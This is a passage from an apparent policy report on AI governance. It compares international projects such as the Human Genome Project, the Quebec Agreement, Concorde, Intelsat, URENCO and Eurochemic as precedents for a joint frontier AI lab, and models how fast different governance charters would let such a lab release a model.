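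One funder with its own money could act quickly. In autumn 1992 the Wellcome Trust bought an empty engineering research site near Cambridge, which became the Sanger Centre, the large British centre in the Human Genome Project. The first scientists moved in in March 1993, and more than 80 people worked there by the end of that year.

The scientists copied the DNA in overlapping pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 letters and worked out where each piece belonged. Without overlaps, three billion letters would make 20,000 pieces of 150,000 letters each. Once the pieces were mapped, a centre could take a chromosome, or part of one, and read its pieces without waiting for anyone else. The project's leaders acknowledged that a few large sequencing centres might have been more efficient, but they wanted any country to be able to take part.

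It also limited the delay a slow partner could cause. Suppose ten equal laboratories share the work and one stops halfway through. If the other nine take over its pieces, the project finishes only about 6% late. China joined less than ten months before the draft was ready, and nobody had to redesign anything.

At the Bermuda meeting, the scientists agreed to put new human sequence online every day, without seeking patents. The earlier US policy had allowed six months before release. Maxson Jones and colleagues find that daily release helped the centres coordinate their work and check its quality. These Bermuda Principles took about two years to become formal policy, because Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own rules on publicly funded research. Maxson Jones and colleagues attribute the principles' adoption partly to the influence of the NIH and the Wellcome Trust.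 Morgan recalls that laboratories had to accept the principles to remain members.

In 1998, the biologist Craig Venter founded the company Celera Genomics and announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, four years before the public project was due to finish. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023), the public project responded by asking for more money and making a rough draft by 2000 its priority. Full-scale work began in March 1999, and in about 15 months the share of the genome covered rose from around 10% to more than 90%. The American president and the British prime minister announced both teams' drafts in June 2000. The public project finished in 2003, two years early.

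Competition probably explains only part of this acceleration. In 1995, scientists had considered producing a draft first but decided it was too soon. By 1999, pilot projects had shown that the method worked, and sequencing machines had improved. Celera gave the public project a reason to publish a useful draft early instead of waiting for a finished version, and strengthened the case for more funding. But the project still took 13 years, and the quick phase came only after scientists had spent years preparing maps and methods and could repeat the same procedure thousands of times.

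### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research at first. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. In October 1941, President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but the British hesitated. By the time they offered closer cooperation in August 1942, the US Army had taken over the American project. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, the Americans probably no longer thought Britain could help much. Most exchange of information then stopped.

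Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute in Quebec on 19 August 1943, two weeks after a British minister brought a draft to Washington. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) records that the agreement took effect the same day. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it. The agreement let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

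The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree on the programme, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Its members could share everything with one another. Scientists could share research with those working on the same part of the project, but exchanges about large plants needed special arrangements approved by the committee.

Working out the detailed rules took until mid-December. Several leading British scientists had arrived in North America on the day of the signing but had to go home because the Americans weren't ready to talk to them. Some came back before the end of the year. Fakley reports that 19 British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and about 35 at Berkeley. Seven of those at Los Alamos headed groups or sections. Los Alamos National Laboratory names Frisch among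 them, as leader of the critical assemblies group.

The US Army kept control throughout. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, limited British participation even after Quebec, according to a comment by his biographer Robert Norris on Restricted Data's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). The British couldn't join the groups at Los Alamos that prepared plutonium, and they got no data from the reactors that produced it. They had little leverage. By late 1943 the Americans expected to spend more than $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year.

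The Combined Policy Committee met only eight times in two years, but this didn't slow the work, because Groves didn't need its approval to build a plant or start an experiment. The main decision that required British consent was whether to use the bomb. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reports that Britain's representative warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon ask for it, and that Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. The first test took place on 16 July, so the two months Britain took to answer caused no delay.

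The bomb's development is weaker evidence for joint projects than it seems. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project*, Groves had chosen Los Alamos as the site by November 1942, nine months before the agreement. He later said that the United States could have managed without the British. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) shows that people still disagree about this. The official American history called Britain's technical contribution "practically nil", while some in Britain claimed that their scientists had invented the bomb. James Tuck, one of the British group, suggested the explosive lenses that helped compress the plutonium evenly. The case shows how quickly a national project can absorb foreign experts, but it provides little evidence of how fast a body run by several governments can build something.

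The speed of the agreement also made it fragile. Roosevelt never showed it to Congress, which passed the Atomic Energy Act (often called the McMahon Act) in 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, forbids exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress finds that effective international safeguards exist. It also restricts almost all data on weapons and nuclear materials, with penalties up to death. A treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement approved by Congress could override the Act only if it came later, so the Quebec Agreement gave Britain no protection. The Act's sponsor, Senator McMahon, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if people had known about the agreement, according to the UK Defence Journal.

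Sharing was already breaking down before the Act. Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that President Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but then said it covered only basic science. Britain wanted help building reactors. It regained some bargaining power because it received half of the new uranium ore and had a growing stockpile, while the Americans were running short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a limited exchange in nine areas. Cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958.

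### Concorde as a test

Concorde shows that few partners, experienced teams and a strong rival are not enough to make a joint project fast. Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner in November 1962. Both had strong aircraft industries, and the Americans and the Soviets were each planning a rival. But passenger service didn't begin until January 1976, more than 13 years later. The estimated development cost rose from about £160 million to more than £1 billion, partly because of inflation, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

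| Condition | A300 | Human Genome Project | Atomic bomb | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few partners | Two governments | Six countries, but five centres did most of the work | Two governments and Canada | Two governments |
| One clear lead | The consortium's managers | Three managers, and two funders paying 90% | US Army | None |
| Experienced teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival or war | American manufacturers | Celera, from 1998 | Germany | American and Soviet projects |
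| Separable work | Mostly | Almost completely | Partly | Partly |
| Familiar technology | Mostly | Yes, by 1999 | No | No |

Concorde had no clear lead partner. Britain and France shared the work and the decisions equally, took turns chairing the main committees, and each had its own assembly line. The engineering was also new, which may have mattered more. The Soviet Tu-144, built by a single country, first flew after 65 months, ten fewer than Concorde, but began carrying passengers later. Joint ownership therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the 13 years Concorde took.

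The Concorde treaty had no exit clause, so when a new British government considered cancelling the project in 1964, it feared that France would take it to court. The treaty bound its partners more tightly than the Quebec Agreement, which was too weak to survive a change of circumstances, but it also kept an uneconomic project going.

Four projects are too few to establish which conditions matter most. The three successes are here because they were quick, so their shared features may be just as common among slow projects. Suppose that one joint project in five is fast, and that 90% of the fast ones and 60% of the slow ones have experienced teams. The chance that a project with an experienced team is fast is then

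(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

An experienced team would raise the odds only from 20% to 27%, even though nearly every fast project had one. A clear lead looks more important, because it is the only condition in the table that all three fast projects met and Concorde didn't. Intelsat, which started quickly, also had a clear lead. But Concorde is only one counterexample, so this is weak evidence.

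### What an AI project could copy

The number of partners is the easiest condition to reproduce. Two or three governments could found a lab and let others join later on the same terms, as China joined the genome project. EFAI began with seven states and the European Commission, more partners than Airbus or the atomic bomb project had.

Starting with an experienced team is much harder. Airbus and the bomb project drew on existing companies and laboratories, but few people outside the leading AI companies have trained a frontier model. A new public lab would have to recruit such people one by one. Forethought's plan to hire an existing company would solve this problem.

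A joint AI lab would have plenty of rivals, but competition helps only if the lab can respond to it. The genome project could ask for more money and change its goal within months of Celera's announcement. If a lab's members have fixed their contributions for five years and its council has to approve every change of plan, the lab will fall further behind as a rival advances. Governments also can't arrange the kind of wartime emergency that gave the bomb project almost unlimited money and priority.

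Founders can give one member or a strong director the lead, but the other members then need protection. Britain gave up its own wartime bomb project and then lost access to the one it had joined. Partners in a US-led AI lab should insist that Congress approve their access rights, even if work starts under an interim agreement. Congress could still override those rights with a later law, but it would at least know it was breaking an agreement.

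An AI lab can separate some of its work as easily as the genome project did. Different countries could collect data, test finished models or try out new methods on small models, and another team could take over if one fell behind. The lab could also adapt the genome project's daily data release by having every site post its experimental results internally each day, including the failures. Publishing the results would suit EFAI's open research, but a lab that wants to lead would be helping its competitors, just as Celera used the public genome project's data. The large training run can't be divided the way the chromosomes were, so one team should control it from start to finish.

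<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the division of work on the A300 and Béteille's role, the dates of the 747, DC-10, Tu-144 and Concorde, Concorde's costs, management and exit clause, the 787's delay, the five largest genome centres, or the date of the first atomic test. These come from the remit and general knowledge and need checking. -->

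## Companies chartered by treaty: Intelsat, URENCO and Eurochemic

Governments can also leave most of the work to a company whose purpose and limits they set by treaty. The company hires staff, signs contracts and serves customers within those limits. A joint AI project set up this way would need its members' consent only on questions that the treaty reserves for them. Airbus Industrie worked somewhat like this, although its owners were companies. Closer precedents are Intelsat; URENCO, which enriches uranium for power stations; and Eurochemic, which recycled spent nuclear fuel.

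### Intelsat's interim agreement

In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system, partly because he wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space. The following year, Congress authorized a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other countries. Communications companies and the public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

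The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains Intelsat's founding documents. Governments signed one agreement on aims and voting. Each then either signed a second agreement, on money and contracts, or chose a telecommunications body to sign it. Britain chose its Postmaster General, Japan chose a telephone company and the United States chose Comsat. The agreements took effect on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature, because only two governments had to sign unconditionally. Governments that still needed approval at home could apply the terms provisionally, as Belgium did.

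Comsat managed the system under a committee of investors, who voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat initially held 61% of the votes. It could win an ordinary vote alone, but on 14 subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. If the committee couldn't agree within 60 days on a budget item, contract or launch for the initial system, Comsat needed only another 8.5%. Britain, the second-largest investor, held 8.4%, while Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. The European members could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days but couldn't block them if those three countries sided with Comsat. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

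A joint AI project could use a similar deadline, but it would need to be shorter, since three 60-day waits would take up most of an eight-month model cycle.

Intelsat's purchasing rules also put speed and quality ahead of national shares. Comsat had to spread contracts among members in proportion to their investments only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. CERN's rules are stricter about national shares, because they can exclude the lowest bidder.

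Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreements took effect. Comsat had already ordered the satellite, so the partners were in effect buying into an existing project. The second agreement kept such contracts in force and made the partners pay their share of Comsat's earlier spending. Intelsat then took until 1969 to achieve basic global coverage, which its members had aimed for by late 1967.

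### What the partners gained later

The partners accepted American control in 1964 because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. The conference on permanent terms began in February 1969 and agreed on a text in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. Intelsat kept operating throughout because the interim terms applied until then.

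| | Interim terms, 1964–73 | Permanent terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, and never below about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat on a six-year contract, then Intelsat's own Director-General |
| Votes by country | None | An assembly with one vote per state |
| Contracts | Shared by investment if bids are comparable | Open international tenders |
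| Members' own international systems | Contrary to the aim of a single global system | Allowed after consultation |

Under the interim terms, the American share couldn't fall below 50.6%, because later members could hold at most 17% of the votes between them and 83% of its original 61% is 50.6%. Under the permanent terms, most board decisions needed two thirds of the votes, so the United States could often still block them. But a proposal also passed if all but three board members supported it, whatever their shares, so the United States needed at least three allies to be sure of blocking one.

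Comsat's position caused resentment because it was at once Intelsat's manager, its largest owner and the American representative. American firms also won most of the early contracts. Comsat's management did not end until 1979, 15 years after the partners joined.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took some of its business, and the United States allowed American companies to compete with it from 1984. The members privatised it in 2001, after competition had cut its prices and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American political motive for supporting it.

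### URENCO

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Their designs are sensitive because enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at much higher concentrations, nuclear bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges before they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The UK Treaty Series published the treaty as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

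The treaty provided for jointly owned companies to build and run the plants on a commercial basis, with equal stakes for the three countries. The governments supervise the companies through a Joint Committee, which has one representative from each country and decides everything unanimously. The committee must approve exports of equipment, licences to outsiders, transfers of secret information and the sites of major plants. It also settles questions about secrecy and safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. The companies must obey its directives, but they can set prices, find customers and run the plants without its approval.

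None of the three countries may use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial centrifuge research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. These rules stop a member from using the partnership's knowledge to build a rival.

The treaty took more than 16 months to come into force, but the partners could exchange secrets immediately. On the day they signed the treaty, they also signed a separate security agreement that took effect at once, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970). Founders of a joint AI lab could do the same, so that their researchers could start work while parliaments considered the main treaty.

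These precautions didn't prevent one of the most damaging thefts in nuclear history. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that did centrifuge research for the partnership. In 1974 colleagues had him translate German designs. He moved back to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and details of suppliers, and led the enrichment programme that produced material for the country's bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

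The Joint Committee's power to veto exports did not stop Khan, because he never applied for an export licence. A joint AI lab could have the same weakness if its members negotiated carefully over which governments may hold the model weights but gave less attention to the data-centre contractors who can access them.

URENCO nevertheless survived and grew. *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020), by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, calls it a major player on the world market, though under pressure from overcapacity. Sharing the technology more widely required further agreements between governments. One in 1992 covered a plant in the United States, and another in 2005 covered a centrifuge venture with the French company Areva, according to Tractatenblad (2005), the Dutch treaty series. Negotiating a new treaty for each major partner is tolerable when a technology stays useful for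 decades, but an AI model would be obsolete before parliaments had approved the treaty.

### Eurochemic

Reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. In the late 1950s only two plants in Europe did this, one in Britain and one in France. Thirteen countries signed a convention in December 1957 to develop the technology together through a new company, Eurochemic, which would become the core of a European industry. Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982) describes the company as a joint stock company, with governments, public institutions and businesses among its shareholders.

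The convention took effect in July 1959, and the pilot plant at Mol in Belgium opened in 1966, more than eight years after the signing. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Eurochemic*, the plant had reprocessed about 213 tonnes of fuel by 1974, including 30.6 tonnes of highly enriched fuel. That is only about 25 tonnes a year. Reprocessing then ended, and the plant shut down in January 1975, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2005).

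By then several members had their own plants. France had opened a much larger one at La Hague in the same year as the Mol plant, and West Germany had opened a pilot plant at Karlsruhe in 1971. The European University Institute's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels* attributes the closure to the Mol plant's small size and competition from national projects. Eurochemic had also trained many specialists and spread the technology among its members, which presumably helped some of them manage without it. Its convention evidently lacked the protection from members' rival projects that URENCO later had.

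The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) praises Eurochemic's science and training but concludes that the company couldn't promote a joint industrial policy. Eurochemic later managed radioactive waste, apparently very well. A new Belgian company, Belgoprocess, took over the site in 1984, according to Belgoprocess' *History*.

### Speed, control, secrecy and survival

| | Intelsat | URENCO | Eurochemic |
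|---|---|---|---|
| From signing to treaty in force | Same day | 16½ months | 19 months |
| First operations | 7½ months after signing | Commercial plants by the late 1970s | More than 8 years after signing |
| Control | Largest investor manages and has most votes | Equal owners, with unanimity on security and exports | Shareholders from 13 countries |
| Members' rival projects | Against the founding aim until 1973 | Barred for commercial centrifuges unless the joint companies decline | Allowed |
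| Secrecy | Members share inventions from joint contracts | Strict, with one disastrous theft | Sharing the technology was part of the purpose |
| Survival | Private since 2001 | Still operating | Reprocessing ended after 8 years |

Organizing a project as a company doesn't by itself make it fast. Intelsat was quick largely because it took over a satellite order, while Eurochemic had to design and build a plant. Rules on whether owners may compete with the company look more important for survival, although three cases can't prove it. Eurochemic competed with its own shareholders from the start and soon lost, whereas URENCO's owners agreed not to compete with it and it is still in business.

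The European lab EFAI may face competition of this kind. Germany is one of its founders, but the German innovation agency SPRIND is also funding up to three frontier labs of its own. If EFAI publishes its methods and trains researchers who then join those labs, it will have achieved much of what its founders want. A joint lab that depended on selling its models couldn't share its methods and researchers so freely.

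### An Intelsat for AI

In March 2025, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought argued that Intelsat is a better precedent for AGI than people usually assume. They expect AGI, unlike CERN's particle physics or the atomic bomb, to be mainly a commercial technology, but one with great strategic importance. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted goodwill in developing countries and needed other countries' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat shows how a joint AGI project might work, but they don't claim that such a project is desirable. MacAskill's later treaty design draws heavily on Intelsat.

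They give three reasons for the quick founding: the United States was in a hurry, it negotiated with a small group of allies, and the interim agreement postponed the hardest disputes. Europe also negotiated as a bloc, which further reduced the number of parties. The main parties first met together in Rome in February 1964, only six months before the signing.

But Intelsat probably wasn't the fastest option. The American telephone company AT&T had been planning its own network of lower-orbit satellites, whose technology was more mature. Forethought thinks this would probably have been the quickest way to an international system, though not a global one. The US government preferred higher-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations. It accepted some delay to get them, just as members of a joint AI project might accept a slower lab in return for safer models.

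The interim stage may be worse for partners in an AI project than it was for Intelsat's. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years. OpenAI took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and at that pace it would release nearly eight new generations in that time. If the most important decisions about AGI come in the first few years, the leading country would make them before its partners gained any real power. Intelsat's default also favoured the United States, because the old terms continued for as long as the negotiations did. Partners in an AI project could insist on a date when the leader's votes fall automatically, unless everyone has agreed otherwise.

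A more basic objection is that Intelsat bought its satellites. Comsat managed the system, but the American manufacturer Hughes built Early Bird. Intelsat therefore shows that a group of governments can buy quickly when a supplier already has a suitable product, but it is little evidence of whether they can create a good manufacturer. Forethought's plan accounts for this by hiring an existing AI company, but the company may not want the job. Hughes could sell satellites to Intelsat without giving up better business elsewhere, whereas a leading AI company that developed models mainly for a joint project might have to give up its most valuable customers.

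The sums were also much smaller. The founders estimated Intelsat's initial cost at $200 million, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. Anthropic recently spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in three weeks. If the cost passed $300 million, the investors had to hold a special conference, and none had to pay for costs above the original estimate. An AI project with the same rule would soon have to rely on its richest member, whose voting share would then grow.

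Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI has more military uses and that governments have been less involved in building it. They also point out that the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines. Allies could therefore demand better terms than Europe got in 1964, though this might make the talks take longer.

### Open Global Investment

Using ordinary companies could avoid the need for a treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to about 20%. He hopes that rival countries would feel less need to race if they shared in the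 profits.

Bostrom considers the plan suitable for short timelines because the companies, stock markets and property laws already exist. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an online summary, estimates that the plan would take months to set up, compared with years for a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI. Some of the summary's ratings are not Bostrom's, but the difference is plausible. The companies could also keep making decisions at their present speed because they would not have to wait for a council.

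Regulation might not keep up with AI companies. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their judgement because nobody can write rules in time. He suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials work inside the company. With weekly meetings, the average wait for a decision would be only three and a half days, if the officials had the authority to decide on the spot.

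Wide shareholding doesn't necessarily spread control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have

(1 × 1,000) / (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) ≈ 91%

of the votes. Foreign investors would get most of the profits but almost no say.

Bostrom also argues that his plan is fairer than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and nobody else owns any of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would have a coefficient of 0.96, while Bostrom estimates 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership. But the nine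 founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's people, and equal ownership among those people would give about 0.91, no worse than Bostrom's plan.

Access is the more serious problem for other governments. When the United States barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June 2026, owning shares in Anthropic would not have restored their access. Bostrom accepts that the host country could restrict sales of the most capable systems. His remedies include placing data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them, and giving foreign governments keys that keep American data centres running. If there were nine key-holders and at least four had to send regular signals, six would have to stop signalling to shut the machines down. The US government seems very unlikely to agree to this for a technology it considers vital to its security.

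Critics quoted in *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* doubt that governments would keep their promises to investors, and say the plan does little about misuse or AI that escapes human control. The researcher Wei Dai objects that it would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that international demand for American bonds shows continued trust in US financial commitments, that governments can add safety rules, and that higher taxes would be compatible with the plan. He concedes that a different arrangement would be better for pausing AI, and says he isn't highly confident in the proposal and wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

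Open Global Investment would probably keep pace with the frontier because it would leave development with the companies already there. For the same reason, it hardly counts as a joint AI project unless governments buy large stakes with real voting power.

### Commercial aims and safety

A company that depends on sales loses money whenever it holds back a finished product. Investors might put up with one withheld model, as OpenAI's apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would object if it happened every year. Bostrom himself lists pressure from activist investors among the reasons AI companies have stayed private. Governments that own shares may be just as impatient if they have promised taxpayers a return.

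URENCO's treaty offers a partial solution because it separates commercial decisions from security decisions. All three governments must approve an export, so any one of them can block it. But the committee must also be unanimous to issue a new directive, so the companies carry on as before if the governments can't agree on one.

Treating an AI company's releases like URENCO's exports would be safer, but it would bring back the wait for approval and give every member a veto over the company's income. A compromise would be to require approval only for models that cross a danger threshold in testing, and to let the company release the others without it.

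<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the details of the Khan theft, the start of URENCO's commercial plants, the opening of the La Hague and Karlsruhe plants, the resentment of Comsat and the American share of early contracts, Hughes as the builder of Early Bird, or the combined population of the nine countries. These come from the remit and general knowledge and need checking. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%, which the text follows. -->

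## Which design would be faster, traced through one model cycle

The treaty companies differed mainly in what they could do without their owners' approval. Plans for joint AI projects differ in the same way, but they usually specify how governments would vote and seldom how often they would meet.

### What the plans settle and what they leave open

Hausenloy and colleagues mostly describe the purpose and security of MAGIC, their proposed lab with a worldwide monopoly. CFG and Forethought describe their proposed institutions in more detail.

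| | MAGIC | CFG | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members pay jointly, with no sum or formula | €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres | Members buy shares, and can also contribute in kind |
| Votes | Not specified | Partly weighted by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions | In proportion to shares, with 52% for the US and a two-thirds rule for major decisions |
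| Director | Not specified | Executive Director, whom the members appoint and can replace | None named; one or more companies develop the models |
| Host | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | A central hub for staff, with computing hubs elsewhere | Half the computing in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Release | After safety checks, by nobody in particular | An expert board proposes major releases and the members approve them | A major decision for the members |
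| Main gaps | Who decides anything | Exact weights and thresholds, and which decisions count as major | How often the members meet, and who supervises the companies |

Forethought's voting rule is ambiguous enough that it could make the project either very fast or very slow. In the main proposal, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which company to hire, what limits to set on the AI's goals, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The draft treaty at the end requires only the two-thirds vote. Neither version specifies whether shares that nobody has bought yet count towards the total.

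At the start, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. If only the founders' shares count, the US has 52/67 ≈ 78% of the votes and could make every major decision alone under the draft treaty. If all shares count, the founders together have 67%, so all nine would have to agree, assuming the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes. Suppose each founder is 90% likely to support a release, independently of the others. The release passes 90% of the time if the US can decide alone, but only 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 39% of the time if all nine must agree. The main proposal, which requires the consent of six founders as well as the American vote, barely lowers the 90%, so it would protect the allies with almost no delay.

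Other authors leave more to negotiation. Belfield thinks consensus, equal votes and weighted votes all risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide after consulting its allies. Abecassis and colleagues want to have an independent leadership run the project under the member states' oversight, but they let the founders choose the voting rules and whether to publish, license or host the models. Leicht would have each government appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to deal with the lab but stay out of its technical work.

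### Five decisions under three charters

To compare designs, we can follow one model from the budget to its release. Suppose the lab needs nine months of work in four steps:

- one month to specify the cluster and agree on a contract, after the budget is in place
- four and a half months to deliver and build the cluster
- a month and a half of training, until the staff need to change something important
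- two more months to finish training and test the model.

The project starts at a random point between meetings, and every request passes the first time.

Under an *all-council charter*, the staff take all five decisions (budget, cluster order, start of the run, change during it and release) to a council that meets every six months. The budget waits three months on average. Each step takes less than six months, so each later approval comes one meeting after the last:

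3 + 4 × 6 = 27 months.

Under a *mixed charter*, the council decides on the budget and the release, and the director decides on everything else. The model is ready nine months after the budget vote, halfway between two meetings, and waits for the meeting at month 12:

3 + 12 = 15 months.

Under a *delegated charter*, the members have already fixed the budget for several years, and a committee that meets every month decides on releases. The finished model waits half a month on average:

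9 + 0.5 = 9.5 months.

| Months from the start | All-council | Mixed | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approved | 3 | 3 | Already in place |
| Cluster ordered | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Run starts | 15 | 8½ | 5½ |
| Change during the run | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| Model finished | 23 | 12 | 9 |
| Model released | 27 | 15 | 9½ |
| Time spent waiting | 18 | 6 | ½ |

Under the all-council charter, the new machines stand idle for six months, partly before the run and partly in the middle of it, unless the staff find other work for them. Some runs need no major change, and the total would then be 21 months.

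Under the mixed charter, even if the engineers cut their work from nine months to seven, the model still comes out at month 15 because it has to wait for the same meeting. If they run more than three months late, the release slips by another six months.

The release committee can also refuse a model more freely because it meets monthly. If it rejects a model, the staff can come back a month later, whereas a council that meets every six months must either approve a model it doubts or delay it by half a year. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra 50 days after withholding it, so a monthly committee could have considered the replacement at its second meeting after the refusal.

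These figures exclude founding and procurement. If the lab has to run a tender as long as JUPITER's (8½ months) before it can order the cluster, the totals rise to 33, 21 and 18 months. The delegated charter's advantage over the mixed one shrinks from five and a half months to three, so a lab with a fast charter also needs a framework contract or something similar. Founding the lab can take longer than the whole model cycle. At the pace of the European lab EFAI (16 to 19 months from the Berlin summit to the start of work), even a lab with a delegated charter and no tender would need more than two years from the first summit to its first model.

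None of the published plans matches the delegated charter, though CFG's comes close. Its leadership runs daily operations and reports to the members every quarter, but the members approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". Suppose they meet quarterly, the money is already in place, and a large training run counts as significant. The cluster is ready after 5½ months and waits another month and a half on average for permission to start. The model is finished 3½ months later, just after the next meeting, and has to wait for the one after that:

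5.5 + 1.5 + 6 = 13 months.

If the members let the director start the run, the total falls to 10½ months. CFG could therefore save two and a half months just by defining "significant" narrowly.

### What each feature saves and what it costs

The table starts from the all-council charter and adds a strong director, a multi-year budget and a release committee, in that order. A different order would divide the savings differently among the three. The figures for pooled cash and few founders come from the earlier calculations of late deliveries and ratification, respectively.

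| Feature | Delay it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong director | 12 months per model (27 to 15) | Members can't stop a bad order or run in advance |
| Multi-year budget | 3 months per model (15 to 12) | Members find it harder to leave or change course |
| Monthly release committee | 2½ months per model (12 to 9½) | Governments without a seat have less say |
| Pooled cash | About 5 months, if seven members would otherwise each deliver equipment three months late on average | Members have no guaranteed work for their industries |
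| Few founders | About 2 months, once, with three founders instead of seven | Less money and fewer chips, and more damage if one leaves |
| Single host | Possibly 2–4 months per large run, compared with training across borders | One government can stop the project |

The director's authority saves the most time because it removes three approvals from the middle of the cycle. CFG would also let the Executive Director appoint and dismiss the other directors, but the members would have to approve any new layer of management.

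A multi-year budget has to grow on a schedule members agree to at the start, or it will buy a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Leicht would have members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure up front, which would stop the United States from luring them away one by one. But Belfield treats members' freedom to withdraw as their main check on the lead government, and Leicht's commitments would remove most of that check. Founders who lock in the money therefore need to give members another form of control.

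Existing bodies that already have funding can make some decisions quickly. The European Commission launched its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a large model, on 13 February 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It picked the winner, a group led by the Italian company Domyn, 18 weeks later (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EFAI's founders took more than a year to get from the Berlin summit to their launch, though founding a lab is a much larger task.

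Having few founding members helps more with voting than with ratification. If each member is 90% likely to agree, a unanimous vote succeeds 73% of the time with three members and 48% with seven. Leicht suggests the EU, Canada and Australia as a core. Others could join later at a higher price, and countries outside the core could pay for access without full votes. But the EU's member governments would first have to agree among themselves, and they took more than two and a half years to agree on their funding for ITER. A core of three individual countries would probably decide faster, though it would have much less to spend.

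### One host or several

A host must offer enough electricity as well as a site the other members accept. Leicht's project would need 5–6 gigawatts for its chips, and Belfield compares 5 gigawatts to the output of the largest nuclear power plants. A small neutral country like Singapore would struggle to supply that. Leicht would spread the data centres among countries that can build quickly and countries with room for very large sites, using nuclear power in France and Finland and renewables in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia. Waiting for one large grid connection could take longer than building several smaller sites.

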